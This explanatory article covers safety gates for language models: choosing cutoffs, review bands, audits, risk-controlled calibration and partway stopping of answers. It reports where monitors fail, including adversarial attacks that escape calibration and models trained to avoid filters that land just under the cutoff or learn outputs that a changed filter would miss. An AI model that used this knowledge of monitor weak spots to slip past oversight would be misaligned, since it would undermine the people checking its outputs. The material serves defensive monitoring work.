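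Few chat users will wait for a human reviewer, so a stronger model usually reviews the cases in the band. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending 8% of prompts to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. With a narrower band, it still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

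A cheaper variant sends only the items that the first model flags for a second check. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested this on malicious instructions hidden in legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened every contract, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the ones it flagged. The second check cut false alarms on a set of harmless controls from 80% to zero without losing any detections, and the pair cost 6.5 times less than running Opus on every contract. This design can reduce false alarms but not missed detections, because Opus checks only the contracts that Haiku flags.

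Both designs need a first score that shows which cases are uncertain. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded educational assessments and passed their least confident decisions to larger ones. This approach cut costs by 49% to 81%. The GPT and Claude pairs showed no statistically detectable loss of agreement with the reference grades. The Gemini pair saved the most money but did measurably worse than its large model alone, because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes.

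### Limited answers and running totals

A gate can give graded responses without using reviewers. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs 1 unit and missing a harmful one costs 840, as the cutoff of 2.326 implies. A limited answer, perhaps one without technical detail, costs a harmless user 0.1 and prevents 80% of the harm from a harmful request. Under the cost rule, the gate gives limited answers to requests scoring between about 1.63 and 2.83 and refuses those scoring higher. The total cost falls by about 35%, but some 49,000 harmless requests per million get a limited answer. The saving depends on the invented 80%, which would be too high if people could piece together a full answer from several limited ones.

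Combining an account's scores works well against users who repeatedly make harmful requests, but the method of combining them matters. Suppose each account makes ten requests with independent scores, and the gate flags 1% of harmless accounts. If all ten requests are harmful, a cutoff on the account's average score catches practically every such account. If only one is harmful, a cutoff on the average catches 8% of these accounts, while a cutoff on the highest score catches 47%.

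Because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks, the deployer has to set the false-positive rate for whole accounts too.

### Audits below the cutoff

A review band lowers the score below which nobody checks a request, but in the running gate, 12 harmful requests per million still score under that new limit of 1.826. Limited answers and running totals rely on the same scores, so they also fail if the scoring model gives an attack a low score. To find such attacks, someone has to check items that the gate passed, including low-scoring ones.

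*Catching One in Five* describes a gate on a food-ordering agent that passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects. In a larger batch of 220, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 conversations, yet the gate passed every one. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores.

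Plain random audits are inefficient when harm is rare. Of every million requests, the running gate at its single cutoff passes about 990,000, of which 25 are harmful. An audit of 10,000 passed requests has a 78% chance of finding no harmful ones, and that result would show only that the rate of harmful requests among those passed is probably below about 300 per million. The audit would catch a large failure, such as a new attack that makes up 1% of traffic, but it can't measure the gate's ordinary miss rate.

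Sampling more heavily near the cutoff finds more misses. Suppose the auditors check 5,000 of the 23,900 requests between 1.826 and 2.326, and another 5,000 of the 966,000 below. They will find about 2.8 misses on average instead of 0.25. To estimate the total, they count each miss from the upper group as 4.8 misses and each from the lower group as 193, because each checked request represents that many in its group. The lower group takes up half the checks and its sample will usually contain no misses, but without it the auditors would never find an attack that scores zero.

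*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for an online platform. A language model labels the sampled content, and the system produces daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals. People should still check some of the model's labels, since it may miss the same things as the gate.

Audits also show whether a different cutoff would be better. According to *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a system that checks only the cases it acted on can't certify cutoffs that would let it act on more cases. Checking a random share of all cases keeps the statistics valid, but a 10% share raises the upper bound on the expected wait tenfold.

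### Choosing a cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

With enough labelled examples, a deployer can choose a cutoff that comes with a statistical guarantee. This is called risk control. For a false-positive limit, one version works like this:

1. Choose the limit ε, such as 1%.
2. Collect n harmless requests like those the gate will receive, and score them.
3. For each possible cutoff, count how many of them it flags.
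4. Use the lowest cutoff at which (flags + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε.

With 999 harmless requests and a limit of 1%, the cutoff can flag at most nine of them. The added 1 stands for the next request, which might also be flagged.

This rule keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over many possible calibration sets. A deployer has only one set and may want 95% confidence that its own cutoff meets the limit. With 1,000 harmless requests, the cutoff can then flag at most four of them. In the running gate, that would lower the true-positive rate from 75% to about 66% on average.

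A small set of examples may not support any cutoff. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless examples, even if none of them triggers a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) had only 23 for one dataset, so its procedure set no cutoff. The false-positive rate there was zero only because the monitor was off.

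The same method can limit misses when calibrated on harmful examples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions. But to keep misses at 10%, the running gate would need a cutoff of about 1.72, which produces nearly 43,000 false alarms per million requests. A single cutoff can rarely meet strict limits on both misses and false alarms, however much calibration data there is.

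### A judge that looks things up or abstains

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies risk control to judges that decide whether factual answers are correct. The judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above one cutoff, it gets three web search results and tries again. If its uncertainty is still above a second cutoff, it abstains and leaves the case for a person. Together, the two cutoffs must keep the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives within a chosen limit.

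They tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four sets, using half for calibration. The average error stayed within the limit for every judge and question set. The price was abstention. The table gives the share of cases in which one judge, Qwen3-8B, gave a verdict on another Qwen3-8B's answers:

| Error limit | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
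| 10% | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 24% | 100% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| 20%, corrected for the search | 93% | 5% | 100% | 30% |

The last row is included because the procedure tries up to a million pairs of cutoffs and keeps the one that allows the most verdicts. A pair can look good by luck, so the stated 95% confidence holds for a pair fixed in advance but not for one chosen by this search. Correcting for the search restores the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues point out that their correction is much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring cutoffs accept nearly the same cases, and they use the uncorrected version for their main results because it kept errors down in practice. Someone who needs the guarantee should use the corrected version, or test cutoffs in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*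 (2026) does.

The second attempt clearly helps. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, it raised the share of verdicts from 5% to 74%. But the paper gives too much of the credit to the search results. When the researchers used the second prompt with the space for evidence left empty, the share was already 57%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the changed prompt. (The paper's text says that no version without retrieval got above 7%, which contradicts its own table.)

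A 20% error limit would be far too loose for most safety decisions, and at 5% these judges leave nearly every case to people. Stronger judges will probably abstain less, but a buyer should ask how many cases would still go to people at the error limit they need.

### Stopping an answer partway

The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tested uses a second model, called a verifier, to score an answer at each step as another model writes it. The monitor stops the answer the first time its safety score falls below a risk-controlled cutoff. They compared it with e-valuator, a more complicated method that weighs the whole history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives these figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%:

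| Material | Bad outputs caught, single cutoff | Bad outputs caught, e-valuator | Average point of alarm, single cutoff | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Maths by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm, harmful text | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

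The single cutoff does nearly as well on three of the four sets. In the red-team conversations, using the history catches many more attacks but takes about twice as long, and a user may already have the harmful content by then.

The quality of the verifier matters more than the choice between the two methods. Schirmer and colleagues had a verifier trained on FineHarm's training data, but used an ordinary Llama Guard for the red-team conversations. When they replaced the maths verifier with the writing model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, detection at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

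### What the guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set, as if someone had drawn both at random from the same pool. Several studies show what happens when they don't:

- *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set cutoffs to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one public collection of chats. The same cutoffs flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another.
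- Gao set cutoffs with 95% confidence of at most 10% false alarms on AgentDojo, a test in which agents meet hidden malicious instructions. On new tasks, the rates were 18.7% to 20%. For the main probe, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 times.
- *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) froze a cutoff that worked when attacks copied text word for word. When the attacks stopped doing so, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case.

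Model updates break the assumption because the calibration scores come from the old model, so the deployer has to reset the cutoff. Badshah and colleagues also say that any change of task, judge or judged model requires recalibration. When they repeated the web searches three months later, many of the pages were different, but their cutoffs still kept the error rates within the limits.

Adversaries are harder to deal with because they look for inputs that the calibration set doesn't contain. A guarantee that the gate misses at most 10% of last month's attacks doesn't cover an attack that somebody designs tomorrow. A limit on false alarms is more durable, since most harmless users aren't trying to change their scores.

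Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. One of Gao's monitors flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack. Another met its 5% false-alarm limit and had an AUROC of 0.92, yet it caught none of the 38 successful attacks.

### Training a model to stay away from the cutoff

Another approach is to change the outputs so that fewer of them land near the line. Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, which can leave its answers only just inside the cutoff, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, propose Boundary Guidance, which rewards answers that score far from the cutoff on either side. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

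R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

where u is a usefulness score, t is the filter's estimate that the answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the cutoff. An obviously harmful answer earns the second part of the reward just as an obviously safe one does, because the filter can easily block it.

They trained four open models with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see, after filtering:

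| Model | Harmfulness before → after | Helpfulness before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and the one drop in helpfulness could have been due to chance. The results come from a single training run per model, with answers of at most 96 tokens.

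This training risks overoptimisation because it optimises against the filter's score. If the filter is confidently wrong about some kind of harmful answer, the model gets the full reward for producing it. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk. Having a separate judge rate the results is a sensible check, but it can't reveal mistakes the judge shares with the filter.

The method also did much worse with weaker filters. When the researchers used ShieldGemma 2B and left out the usefulness score, the 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With Llama Guard 2 and the same reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything.

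They leave open what happens if the filter changes after training. By then, the model may have learned to produce blatantly harmful answers because the old filter blocked them. A review band would give little warning, because training has moved answers out of it. Anyone using this method should audit answers that the filter confidently calls safe, and test the model with the filter switched off.

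### The case for keeping one line

A single cutoff gives an immediate decision and treats equal scores equally, while two reviewers may disagree about the same request. It also makes responsibility easier to trace, because an organization can record who chose the number and why, then rerun old scores to check that the software applied it. With a review band, a harmful request may have got through because of where the lower edge was set, a reviewer's decision or a full queue, so an investigator needs records of all three.

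A single cutoff is also easier to evaluate, because the team has only one pair of error rates to measure. Each added cutoff or reviewer needs its own labelled examples, and harmful examples are scarce. Schirmer and colleagues' results suggest that a team with a limited budget will often gain more from improving the score than from using a more elaborate decision rule.

Bands still have cutoffs at their edges. In the running gate, a request that scores 1.82 passes without review, while one that scores 1.83 is reviewed, though both have about a 1 in 3,800 chance of being harmful. The change from passing to review is smaller than the change from passing to blocking, but rewording a request can still move it across the edge. At the upper edge, the gate blocks requests without review even though only about 1 in 190 of them is harmful.

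Named categories also have boundaries. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" class for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on who is judging. A service still has to decide how to handle that content. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a similar "needs caution" class. The guard has two variants, one that treats the class as unsafe and one that treats it as safe, so choosing a variant reduces the band to a single cutoff.

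A model update moves scores across both edges of the review band at once. If every score in the running gate rises by 0.5, the review queue grows from 31,600 to about 82,400 requests per million, and harmless requests blocked without review rise from about 2,360 to 9,999. A team with only enough reviewers for the old queue would have to apply its rule for unreviewed requests to more than half of the new one.
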